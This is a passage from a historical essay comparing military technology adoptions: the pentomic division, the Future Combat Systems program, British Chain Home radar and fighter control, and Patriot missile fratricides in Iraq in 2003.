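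Trauschweizer notes that the German army, despite its caution, reorganized all its divisions at the same time because it urgently needed more units, and that observers at the neighboring NATO headquarters feared this would weaken the army at a bad moment. Unlike the Americans, however, the Germans ran trials before committing and chose a structure that kept supplies and an intermediate commander close to the fighting.

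They also had an easier task. They planned to fight only at home, so they did not have to fit a division into aircraft, and they were still building their army, so they had less to dismantle. Their brigades never faced a Soviet attack either, but a NATO military committee that reviewed the brigade-based division in January 1960 judged it very well suited to combat in Europe and recommended it as the alliance's standard.

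### Back to three

American commanders in Germany had begun to fix the structure themselves. Eddleman grouped battle groups into makeshift brigades, and when he became the Army's vice chief of staff he ordered plans for a more flexible division. Planners delivered them in less than three months. The new division, called ROAD (Reorganization Objective Army Division), had three brigade headquarters, each able to command two to five battalions, and commanders could move battalions between brigades to suit the mission. John Heintges, who had led the American military advisers in Germany, believed Eddleman had simply copied the Germans.

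The Army's new chief of staff approved ROAD in April 1961, and President Kennedy announced it to Congress on May 25. The secretary of defense ordered the change in January 1962. The Berlin crisis delayed most of it until fiscal year 1964, which began in July 1963. Taylor thought it was too soon to give up his design.

Accounts of how long the pentomic division lasted differ because they start and stop at different events. Williams dates it from 1956 to 1962 but also refers to four years of experiments, and Byler (2020), in *The Pentomic Transition*, gives a little more than six years. Plummer's figure of nearly a decade fits only if it includes the planning and tests of 1954–55 and runs until the last divisions had converted to ROAD. The Army was fully pentomic for about four years, from mid-1958 until conversions to ROAD began. Nearly seven years passed between Taylor's announcement and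 the main phase of those conversions.

The Army took longer to undo the reform than to make it. It converted all its divisions within about 20 months of the announcement. It began to study a replacement in January 1959, while the last of the new units were still settling in, but most divisions did not change back for at least four and a half years.

### Why Taylor went ahead

Many historians cite money as a reason for the reform. Eisenhower's strategy relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which the Air Force and Navy would carry out. Byler reports that by 1957 the Army received 22% of the defense budget, less than half the Air Force's share. In *Pentomic Doctrine*, Smith (1994) also traces the reform to political pressure and competition between the services for shrinking budgets. Taylor recalled in his memoirs that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson once returned an Army budget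 full of rifles and trucks and told him to ask for "newfangled" items with public appeal. Putting atomic weapons in every division gave the Army a claim to part of the nuclear arsenal.

The historian Kalev Sepp disputes part of this explanation in "The Pentomic Puzzle" (2001). Sepp finds no evidence that cuts in the Army's size drove the change. He attributes it to the wartime experience of Taylor, Gavin and Matthew Ridgway, who preceded Taylor as chief of staff. All three had commanded airborne troops, who fought in scattered groups with light weapons and little contact with higher headquarters. Taylor's division, the 101st Airborne, controlled five separate fighting units during the Battle of the Bulge. Later, in Korea, Taylor urged the South Korean army to try divisions with five main elements.

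Troop numbers support Sepp on force cuts, at least in Germany. The Army had 202,580 soldiers there in November 1956 and planned for 202,200 after the reorganization, since most people who left the divisions would move to support units at higher levels. Williams puts the new division's cost per soldier about 35% above the old one's. Based on that estimate and Taylor's figures for Congress, an infantry division with a fifth fewer soldiers would have cost roughly 6% more in total.

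But a service can compete for money and influence without being ordered to shrink. Trauschweizer says the Defense Department pressed for smaller divisions when the Army's own evidence favored larger ones, and argues that Taylor had a political aim of his own. Taylor wanted to move national strategy away from massive retaliation and toward the ability to fight limited wars, and he needed a reform that appeared to follow existing policy. The enlarged division that came out of the 1955 tests would have drawn heavy criticism in Washington.

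Taylor's airborne background helps explain the division's five-part structure and his preference for light, scattered units, but not why he accepted such a small division so quickly. Ridgway and Gavin shared his wartime experience, but Ridgway had wanted larger, heavier divisions that could absorb losses, and Gavin wanted 2,000 or 3,000 soldiers in each battle group, more than Taylor's design provided. Gavin called the result "really a mess" and badly short of artillery. Taylor, however, had to defend the Army's budget in 1956, and a small atomic division was much easier to justify than the larger one his generals had tested.

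## Future Combat Systems, 2003–2009: an army planned around an unbuilt network

Four decades after the Army gave up its pentomic divisions, it again planned to rebuild itself around a new technology, this time a wireless network. Under the Future Combat Systems (FCS) program, 15 brigades would receive new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors that all shared information. The program was the largest purchase the Army had ever attempted. Full development began in May 2003, and the Pentagon canceled the program in June 2009, before any brigade had converted.

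### Information in place of armor

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, the U.S. Army never sent a unit into combat. Its heavy divisions were slow to move, and its light divisions were weak once they arrived. That October the new chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, promised an army that could put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours and five divisions within 30 days.

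To move that fast, the Army wanted armored vehicles that fit inside a C-130, a medium transport plane. That limited them to about 19 tons, compared with more than 60 for an Abrams tank. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a study the Army commissioned after the cancellation, explains how planners expected to make up for the missing armor. Sensors would find the enemy, the network would pass the information around the brigade, and the brigade would strike from a distance before the enemy could shoot back.

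The full plan had 18 systems: eight manned vehicles, four kinds of drone, three kinds of ground robot, a missile launcher, a smart munition and a family of ground sensors. The idea grew out of war games that the Army began in 1997 and set about 20 years in the future. The Army meant the games to raise questions about the concept, but their sponsors were sometimes tempted to treat the results as proof that it worked. The players assumed that commanders would have an excellent picture of the battlefield, so the games could not show whether this was possible.

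### What the vehicles needed from the network

A light vehicle's thin armor made sense only if the network warned its crew in time. Without that warning, the Army would have bought a worse tank. RAND criticizes the concept as all-or-nothing, because even a network that worked fairly well would not have made the vehicles reasonably safe.

The Future Combat Systems (FCS) program did not control the main parts of its network. Its requirements named two separate communications programs, the Joint Tactical Radio System and the Warfighter Information Network–Tactical, and this discouraged engineers from considering other radios. Route Fifty's *GAO says Future Combat Systems pillars are on shaky ground* (2005) reports that both were behind schedule because of immature technology, as was the software meant to tie FCS together. For several years, managers of the two programs kept their engineers from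 talking to FCS engineers because they worried that word of technical problems would get out. The specifications for the vehicle radio did not cover the temperatures that FCS planners expected inside the vehicles. Defense Industry Daily's *GAO Future Combat Systems Report* (2008) reports that in March 2008, almost five years into development, GAO could not tell whether or when the Army would be able to build the network.

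The software for combining sensor reports also fell short. The 2003 requirements called for it to merge reports into a shared picture of enemy, friendly and civilian positions "without a Soldier in the loop". Over the next few years the Army reduced this requirement to sorting and matching reports, because fuller automation was not feasible. People would have to assemble the picture, which required more analysts and added traffic to a network already short of capacity.

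Early modeling had shown that the network would always fail in some situations, so the officers writing the requirements kept asking for armor. By mid-2003 the lightest vehicle weighed 21.5 tons when prepared for transport, and the mobile cannon weighed 25.3. Extra armor required a bigger engine and stronger suspension, which added more weight. Engineers called this cycle a "death spiral". The Army raised the limit for a fully equipped vehicle to 24 tons, then 27.4, and finally 30.

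The Army never formally dropped the 19-ton limit for air transport, but it allowed vehicles to fly with less fuel, ammunition and armor, and extended the time for getting a vehicle ready to fight from 30 minutes to as much as six hours. Brigades were supposed to fight on arrival, but they would have needed their first hours on the ground to attach armor.

### Designing, testing and buying at the same time

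The Army first planned to begin full development in 2006, but in late 2001 it moved the start to 2003 so that it could equip its first unit by the end of the decade. Meeting that date required concurrency, which means designing, testing and buying a system at the same time. Concurrency saves years if the design is sound, but otherwise engineers find the faults after production has started. Sickler (2021) notes in *The Technology Triad* that FCS took concurrency further, because the Army also meant to develop its new organization and way of fighting alongside the equipment.

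Under the 2003 schedule, the Army would approve initial production in February 2008 and equip the first battalion in December 2010. It would not hold the operational test of a full brigade until June 2012, more than four years after approving production. By 2007, the date for equipping the first battalion had slipped to August 2015.

The Army also rushed the requirements. A new office drafted more than 550 of them in about four months in 2002, and some engineers started designing before they knew what the Army wanted. In the version the Pentagon approved in April 2003, 170 of the 560 requirements had a goal but no minimum. The largest group of these dealt mainly with the network and what it would let soldiers know. Because a system cannot fail a requirement that has no minimum, it was hardest to hold the program accountable for the network, its most uncertain part.

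During the same years the Army bought another light armored vehicle, the Stryker, based on an existing Canadian design. It signed the contract in November 2000 and had a Stryker brigade in Iraq three years later. This showed that the Army could have a lighter brigade without waiting for a revolutionary network, although the Stryker was a far more modest project than FCS, which might not have been able to move as quickly.

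### A contractor to manage the whole program

The Army had too few engineers to run a program of this size. In March 2002, the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, hired Boeing and its partner SAIC as lead systems integrator. In that role, the companies would define the overall system, choose and supervise subcontractors, and make all the parts work together. The Army could veto their choice of subcontractors, and its officials helped lead the joint teams that did the work.

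RAND gives the arrangement some credit for attracting industry's best people and for running supplier competitions quickly. But because Army officials took part in so many decisions, Boeing could always point to something the government had done when work went badly, and the Army found it hard to pay less than the full performance fee. The Army had hired an integrator because it had too few engineers, and for the same reason it was poorly equipped to check the integrator's work.

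### Software and cost

Software controlled 95% of what FCS was supposed to do, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). By 2008 the program expected to need 95.1 million lines of code, almost triple the 2003 figure. The next two largest military software projects had 24.5 million and 22.9 million lines. The Army's program office replied that the program was nowhere close to failure, according to Defense One's *GAO says FCS threatened by software bloat* (2008).

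Published costs for FCS range from $14 billion to more than $300 billion, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $77.8 billion (2003) | Developing 14 systems and buying them for 15 brigades, in 2003 dollars |
| $120.2 billion (2005) | The same, with all 18 systems |
| $113.2 billion (2007) | The same, after a cut back to 14 systems |
| $160.9 billion (2008) | The Army's estimate for 14 systems as GAO cited it, probably with future inflation included |
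| $229.5 billion (2006) | The program's estimate of development, purchase and operating costs over the equipment's life, in 2003 dollars |
| $295–307 billion (2006) | The same lifetime costs as estimated by independent Pentagon analysts |
| About $14 billion | Money spent by the time of cancellation, according to RAND |
| Nearly $20 billion | Sickler's estimate of the loss, given without a breakdown |

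RAND's figure is the best estimate of the Army's loss, since the program's own accounts showed $11.3 billion spent by the end of 2007. Plummer's "tens of billions" is too high unless it includes related research and communications programs.

The program office blamed at least 90% of the cost increase between 2003 and 2005 on the Army's own changes, such as restoring systems it had postponed. This excuse is weaker than it sounds because the Army had postponed those systems in 2003 to make the plan affordable, so the first estimate had never covered the whole force the Army intended to build.

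### Why the reviews did not stop it

At the main review in May 2003, a Pentagon board approved full development on condition that the program complete several unfinished items. The board was due to check on them in November 2004, but the meeting slipped to June 2005, and by then officials saw it as a formality. The board did not reconsider whether the technology was ready, although many of the program's critical technologies, which eventually numbered 44, had been too immature in 2003. In 2006, GAO found that the program still lacked knowledge it should have had before development began.

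The study meant to establish a need for FCS was almost certain to find one, because analysts compared the existing Army with the future force that Shinseki had described and counted every difference as a gap to fill. They did not ask whether the future force was necessary or possible. Defense News' *30 Years* also points out that the program had no mechanism for rechecking its main assumptions.

Independent review teams might have asked these questions, but many of their members had worked on the program or had other ties to it. Program officials told RAND that some teams also lacked the expertise or standing to be heard. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress when a major program's cost rises too far above its official baseline, but the 2005 restructuring set a new baseline, so the jump to $120.2 billion did not trigger a notification.

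Managers of other Army programs had a financial reason not to question FCS. They found that their programs needed a connection to it to keep their funding, and at times the list of connected programs ran to more than a hundred.

### What Iraq showed

The Army's 2002 operating plan described insurgents who would hide among civilians and attack from close range. But planners assumed that a brigade built to defeat a modern army could also handle weaker opponents.

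The Defense Intelligence Agency objected to this in its comments on the January 2005 requirements. It warned that a force able to recognize tanks might not recognize an armed man in a crowd or a hidden bomb. It also said that relying on information this way created an "insatiable and unrealistic" demand for intelligence. The requirements office replied that it did not assume the sensors would find every threat. But if the sensors could miss some threats, the vehicles needed enough armor to survive them.

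By then roadside bombs were the main danger to American soldiers in Iraq. Sensors and jammers could not reliably stop them, so the Pentagon bought heavily armored trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below. The FCS vehicles had flat bottoms 18 inches off the ground. General George Casey, the Army's chief of staff, told senators in 2009 that this design was "clearly not survivable" in such a war. The Army did not ask for a V-shaped hull kit until the fall of 2008. Between 2003 and 2006, most of the unclassified changes to the vehicles' protection requirements dealt with dangers such as chemical and nuclear weapons.

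No FCS brigade fought in Iraq, so the war tested the assumption behind the program but not its equipment. The finished network might have performed better than the sensors available in 2005, particularly against tanks in open country. But the Army had promised a force that would dominate every kind of war, and it had no evidence that the network could protect soldiers in Iraq.

### The case for the program

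RAND judged that the Army's intent was largely correct but that the execution failed. It saw value in designing a brigade as a whole instead of buying each vehicle separately. From 2004, the Army tried to pass finished pieces of FCS to existing brigades, including ground sensors, a small robot and a small drone. Sickler sees indications that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used FCS-related technology effectively. But the direct results were meager. By 2012, only a few items from the first planned package were still in development, and preparing them had taken time away from the main program.

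A better argument is that the Pentagon stopped in time. FCS had not converted any divisions and the Army still had its tanks, whereas the pentomic reform converted every division before anyone knew whether it worked. GAO noted in 2007 that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to decide in early 2009 whether to continue. In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the vehicles. He cited unanswered questions about their design, the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, the contractor's fees and the program's lack of any role for the armored trucks the Pentagon had just bought.

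A fixed decision date did help, because it kept the Army's losses mostly financial. But the decision came six years into development, and in good part because of a war that the program's planners had not expected. The Army had also left upgrades to current equipment $14 billion short in its 2002 budget, partly to fund research for the future force. If the program had continued on those terms, the existing force, which was the Army's fallback, would have grown weaker every year that FCS was late.

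### Warnings on paper before 2005

Several warnings about FCS date from before or shortly after the May 2003 review:

- In July 2000 DARPA's director said publicly that the program was high-risk and would probably run into both technical and conceptual problems.
- In June 2002 an Army transport agency warned that a 19-ton load would severely limit a C-130 in hot weather or at high altitude. Two months later it advised planners to expect vehicles to gain 25% in weight over their lives, which would reduce the plane's range to zero.
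- In September 2002 Boeing recommended a limit of 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on where the planes could refuel.
- In April 2003 independent Pentagon analysts put development costs at $24.8 billion. The Army's official figure the next month was $18.1 billion.
- By August 2003 GAO had pointed out that the Army was allowing less time for a network and many systems than the Pentagon usually needs for one advanced system.

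Some expert advice was favorable. In a 2000 study, the Army Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, found that the technologies were "largely available" for development to start in 2006. Supporters could reasonably cite this in favor of the idea, but not in favor of starting in 2003. The failure to heed the warnings about weight is the hardest to excuse, because those warnings did not depend on any forecast about networks. When the program passed its review in May 2003, every vehicle in the plan was already over the weight limit.

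## British radar and fighter control, 1935–1940: early adoption that worked

While the British army was building its tank brigades, the Royal Air Force (RAF) was reorganizing Britain's air defense around radar, an equally new technology. On February 26, 1935, Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, showed that a receiver on the ground could detect a bomber by the BBC transmission it reflected. Five years later the RAF used radar to direct its fighters in the Battle of Britain, and the German air force failed to destroy those fighters.

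Britain had no good alternative to radar for detecting approaching bombers. In 1928 a government committee concluded that listening for engines was the only method with any hope of success (Air Ministry, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*, 1963). But a passing flock of birds could drown out the sound of a bomber, as the historian Derek Wood recalled in a talk printed in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991).

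Watson-Watt's team started work at a disused airfield in May 1935, with £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July, the team could detect aircraft up to 39 miles away. According to Purbeck Radar, a local history site, the plan was to build one full-scale station, then a group around the Thames Estuary if the first one worked, and finally a chain along the south and east coasts. Five stations were working by the summer of 1938.

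### The case for the third best

The main stations, known as Chain Home, were crude. They used wavelengths of more than 10 meters, and their fixed masts transmitted over a wide area at once instead of sweeping it with a narrow beam. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* points out that Germany had some of the world's best radar designs in 1939.

Watson-Watt believed in giving the armed forces the third-best design to use in the meantime, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes" (from his memoirs, quoted in Glueckstein 2022). The enemy would choose when the war began, and a better radar delivered in 1942 would have been useless in 1940.

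The slogan is no help in telling a usable third-best design from a useless one. Watson-Watt wrote it down after the war and admitted that the policy had been unconscious at the time. But he did not apply it to testing. In June 1936 he complained to Winston Churchill, then out of office, that the RAF's direction-finding organization had never faced anything like wartime conditions.

### One raid in the summer of 1940

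*The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946) describes the finished system. Hugh Dowding had led Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain, since 1936. Chain Home radar stations, about 30 miles apart along the English coast, could detect German bombers as they gained height over northern France. The stations' average range was 80 miles, which a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covered in 19 minutes. They missed anything below 1,000 feet, so smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles covered the lower altitudes.

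The station crews telephoned their readings to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, outside London. Its staff combined conflicting reports into one track, gave the raid a number and passed the track to several operations rooms at the same time, where plotters marked it with counters on a large map table. The counters came in three colors, one for each five-minute period, and the plotters removed them after 15 minutes so that nobody sent fighters to an old position.

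Headquarters decides whether the aircraft are hostile. The regional group commander chooses which sectors respond and with how many fighters. The sector controller then picks the squadrons and guides them by radio. He knows where they are because selected fighters automatically transmit a signal for about 15 seconds each minute, and ground stations take bearings on it. When the squadron leader sees the enemy, he takes over from the controller.

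Radar did not cover the land, so once bombers crossed the coast, about 30,000 members of the Observer Corps tracked them by sight and sound. If aircraft flew in too low for radar to detect, the observers' first report was logged as a new raid with its own number. At night or when aircraft were above cloud, observers had only engine noise, which was too imprecise for guiding fighters.

### Why the filter room mattered

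A Chain Home station could measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but its error in direction could put the aircraft as much as 20 miles from its true position. Filter room staff therefore relied on distances. If one station reported an aircraft 60 miles away and its neighbor reported it 50 miles away, the staff found the point at sea where arcs drawn at those distances from the two stations crossed. Scientists worked out this method, called range-cutting, by tracking test flights and comparing the results.

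Height was harder to determine. Before the Battle of Britain, the evidence on the height of one German Dornier bomber was contradictory, and at least one station gave a direct reading of 5,000 feet. A scientist in the filter room settled on 18,000 feet, and fighters found the bomber at that height. Relying on the 5,000-foot reading would have sent them more than two miles too low. Estimates of the number of aircraft never became reliable, and Dowding reports that they were sometimes wrong by 300% or 400%.

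This work took skill, and RAF operators who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day for six months did it better than the scientists who had invented the system. The first filterers were sergeants and corporals who lacked the authority to deal with station staff and plotters, so in early 1940 the scientists persuaded Fighter Command to use officers instead. The RAF's selection center then sent stockbrokers, who were able but not the right sort, according to the Air Ministry's history.

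Adolf Galland, who commanded Germany's fighter force later in the war, called the British radar and control network a bitter surprise. Germany had excellent radar of its own, so Britain's advantage in 1940 came largely from how it used its radar.

### The Biggin Hill trials

Detecting a bomber helps little if no fighter can reach it. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defense, wanted to know how quickly a fighter could intercept a bomber if its approximate position was known ten minutes before it reached the coast. He pressed for trials despite strong resistance from some senior officers, according to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*.

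The trials began at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London, on August 5, 1936. The station commander ran them with a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins. Two navigation officers in the operations room worked out courses for the fighters. The fullest account is *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* by Campbell, whose father, Sholto Douglas, organized the trials for the Air Ministry.

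At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers began to change course freely, the navigators had to keep working out new courses, which caused delays, and some interceptions failed. Later the bombers could also change height and speed. By April 1937, the controllers were bringing fighters to within three miles of these bombers in 17 of 20 trials.

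The trials changed how the RAF controlled its fighters. Estimating a fighter's position from its speed and heading became less accurate with every turn, so controllers needed radio bearings on their own aircraft. The navigators considered using a machine to calculate courses but decided at first that judging them by eye, with practice, worked better. Fighter Command eventually adopted the method developed in the trials everywhere.

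None of these trials used radar, because no station was available to Biggin Hill until after April 1937. The RAF could therefore find out whether its people could do their part before the equipment was ready. The team also repeated the same task many times and gradually made it harder, whereas the army had run each of its big tank exercises only once. But 20 trials is a small number, the aircraft standing in for bombers were too slow, and three miles was close enough only if the pilot could see that far. Tizard concluded that the method would work against mass raids by day but not at night.

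### From trials to exercises

The first attempt to demonstrate radar's use for interception, in 1936, was "almost disastrous", according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, engineers had also built an automatic display for the results, but it was so unreliable that they soon went back to the telephone. In 1937, Watson-Watt set up the group that developed the filter room.

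The five working stations took part in the air exercises of August 1938 and went into continuous operation in September, during the Munich crisis over Czechoslovakia. The filter room moved to Fighter Command that November, and the exercises of summer 1939 were its first major test under RAF control. Scientists watched the filter room staff and the controllers in the groups' operations rooms, and the RAF immediately made most of the changes they recommended. The scientists called this work operational research, the scientific study of how forces carry out real operations, and Dowding asked for a permanent team.

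After the exercises, Dowding told the press he was confident that any air attack on Britain would soon be brought to a standstill (Auckland Star, *Britain's Chief Air Marshal*, 1939), but less than four weeks later some of his pilots shot down others.

### Barking Creek, September 6, 1939

On the third morning after Britain declared war, a searchlight crew on Mersea Island in Essex heard an aircraft above thick fog, and the RAF sent up fighters to investigate. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) uses squadron records to reconstruct what followed. The nearby radar station at Canewdon had an electronic block that should have removed echoes from behind the station, over land, but it had failed, so the British fighters looked like raiders coming in from the sea. Controllers sent up more fighters, which appeared as more raiders, until 116 aircraft had taken off.

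Spitfires of 74 Squadron then attacked two Hurricanes of 56 Squadron. They killed Montagu Hulton-Harrop, the first RAF fighter pilot to die in the war, and forced Frank Rose to crash-land. The official statement said only that the enemy had turned back and that coastal guns had fired on returning British aircraft, according to Papers Past's *A False Alarm*.

The causes remain in dispute, partly because the transcript of the court-martial has never surfaced. Some pilots heard that the original aircraft was British, but Dowding said in 1954 that it was a Dutch civilian plane. According to many accounts, Rose and Hulton-Harrop took off without permission, but Rose said in a statement released in 2014 that his commander had ordered him to his aircraft. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1939* blames the technical fault and a series of further errors.

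The court acquitted the two Spitfire pilots who had fired. Their flight commander, Adolf Malan, testified that he had canceled his order to attack, but nobody in the squadron heard him do so. Black suggests that the automatic position signal cut off Malan's radio at that moment. This is possible, but the signal lasted only 14 seconds in each minute, so it had about a one in four chance of blocking a short message, even if his aircraft carried the device.

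The system's designers had known since the Biggin Hill trials that they needed a way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A device that marked the radar echoes of British aircraft existed, but installation was far behind schedule. Engineers should have fixed the Canewdon fault earlier in 1939, but they did not find it until a week after the shooting. The RAF then improved training in aircraft recognition and radar operation. The device became generally available during 1940, but not every aircraft had it when the battle began.

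The warning system failed again on October 16, when German bombers attacked warships in the Firth of Forth, in Scotland. The local gun control room received no warning until some of its guns were already firing, and one crew was drilling with dummy ammunition when a bomber appeared, according to ibiblio's *The Opening Phase*, a chapter of the British official history. From then on, scientists at Fighter Command analyzed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. At night the filter officers dictated reports to the radar stations and included criticism of each station's performance.

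### Why the commitment was safe enough

The RAF was committed to radar by 1940. Dowding wrote that nothing else could have given the same warning, so the RAF had no adequate fallback over the sea. But it used radar for a narrow job, detecting daylight raids early enough for fighters to meet them. When the Germans turned to night bombing, the same system could not guide fighters accurately enough. Night defense needed radar inside the fighters and a new kind of ground station, and neither was effective until 1941.

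The RAF kept its older methods alongside radar. The Observer Corps dated from 1925, and its map grids and plotting routines went back to the defense of London in 1918. The RAF expanded the corps as it built the radar chain, whereas the army let its infantry and artillery forget how to fight beside tanks, partly because rearmament funding favored the air force. The RAF also had spare operations rooms, and when bombing knocked out the radar station at Poling, on the south coast, a mobile set was working in nearby woods within about a day and a half.

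The RAF corrected procedures and training quickly, but corrections that required new equipment were slow. In 1940 mass raids sometimes overloaded the reporting system, and scientists recommended dividing the work of the central filter room among the regional groups. Because this meant rearranging telephone lines across the country, the RAF did not finish until September 1941, according to a report by Dowding's successor in The London Gazette.

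### Time and luck

Dowding says the RAF built the system in steps over about four years, whereas a 2026 US rule calls for fielding new AI models within 30 days. The RAF also had ten months between the declaration of war and the start of the battle, which it could not have counted on. In September 1939 nearly half the German air force was on the Polish front, and the official history finds no evidence of even a provisional German plan to use the rest against Britain. An attack that autumn would have met a system that had just mistaken its own fighters for the enemy and had no special stations for detecting low-flying aircraft, the first of which joined the chain at the end of 1939.

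German mistakes helped too. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, decided in August 1940 that attacks on the radar stations were not working. When the mobile set near Poling began transmitting, German listeners could not tell where the signals came from and assumed the chain was still intact. The masts were also hard to bomb because pilots tended to veer away from the maze of wires around them, but the RAF did not know this when it built the masts.

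Even with this luck, Britain won only narrowly. Dowding called the situation "critical in the extreme" and wrote that most of his squadrons had been reduced to training units. Christopher Foxley-Norris, a veteran of the battle, later had to write a staff college exercise on it. When he weighed the two sides by the usual methods, he found that the Germans were bound to win, and his superior told him to fudge the result.

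## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003: automation that operators could not question

In 1940, staff in Fighter Command's filter room sorted radar readings and could overrule those they did not believe. By 2003, software did most of this sorting in Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defense system. During the invasion of Iraq, between March 23 and April 2, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing all three people aboard. During the same period, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking his plane.

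The Army had fielded Patriot in 1984, and it was good at shooting down missiles. But it was immature in the sense that nobody had shown its automation would work with ordinary crews and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

### A missile-defense mode in a crowded sky

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with two operators. The operators must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless they stop it.

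John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies found that the mode's rules handled unusual or ambiguous cases too poorly for that setting, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

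In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army was delighted and kept using the mode. According to Hawley, it then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

In 2003 coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test that counted errors per flight. But American batteries engaged only 11 targets in the war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. When real missiles are this rare, even a tiny error rate per flight makes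 friendly aircraft a large share of the targets engaged. The board noted that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

The board also called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine missiles, hit at least eight, and prevented any damage or deaths. The automation did the job its designers intended, which was to survive a heavy missile attack.

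### The British Tornado, March 23

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in a Tornado strike aircraft, the second of a pair.

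As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

An identification signal should still have protected the aircraft. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe," that answers a coded radio query. The battery sent the encrypted query and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's device before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home without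 IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing that their device had failed.

All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The operators could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

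The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the board. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is more credible because the board worked from witness statements and shared evidence with the American investigators, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The crew fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed. The missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

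The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. So the operators could have questioned the classification, at least by holding fire. They had little reason to, because their training had covered generic threats, with little on false alarms. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real missile might have destroyed their radar. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

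### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot south of Najaf learned from his instruments that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. CBS News reported that the missile damaged a Patriot radar but hurt nobody. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military software accidents, notes that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them.

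Operators had their own doubts by then. A television reporter with a Patriot unit, quoted in the AI Incident Database, described false ballistic missile tracks on the screens and crews wondering which ones were real. After the Tornado was lost, units began to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile launched, but the software stayed in automatic mode.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars close together could create such ghost tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report added very little evidence that the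 missile was real.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the point where the missile should have been, it turned on its own seeker and detected White's jet.

The standby rule was sensible, and units had improvised it within days. It put a person back in charge of the launch, but it also meant that an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps launchers ready but requires an operator to approve each engagement.

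Investigators were harder on this crew. Central Command said in its summary that soldiers had violated launch procedures, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The director misjudged the effect of the order, but the arrangement was less than two weeks old, so few people could have practiced with it.

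The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The coalition had no other quick way to correct its reliance on the automation. By luck, no more Iraqi missiles came, so no one died as a result of the decision.

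### What the Army knew beforehand

The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF signal was "not exactly a surprise," because many training exercises had shown it. The board remained puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

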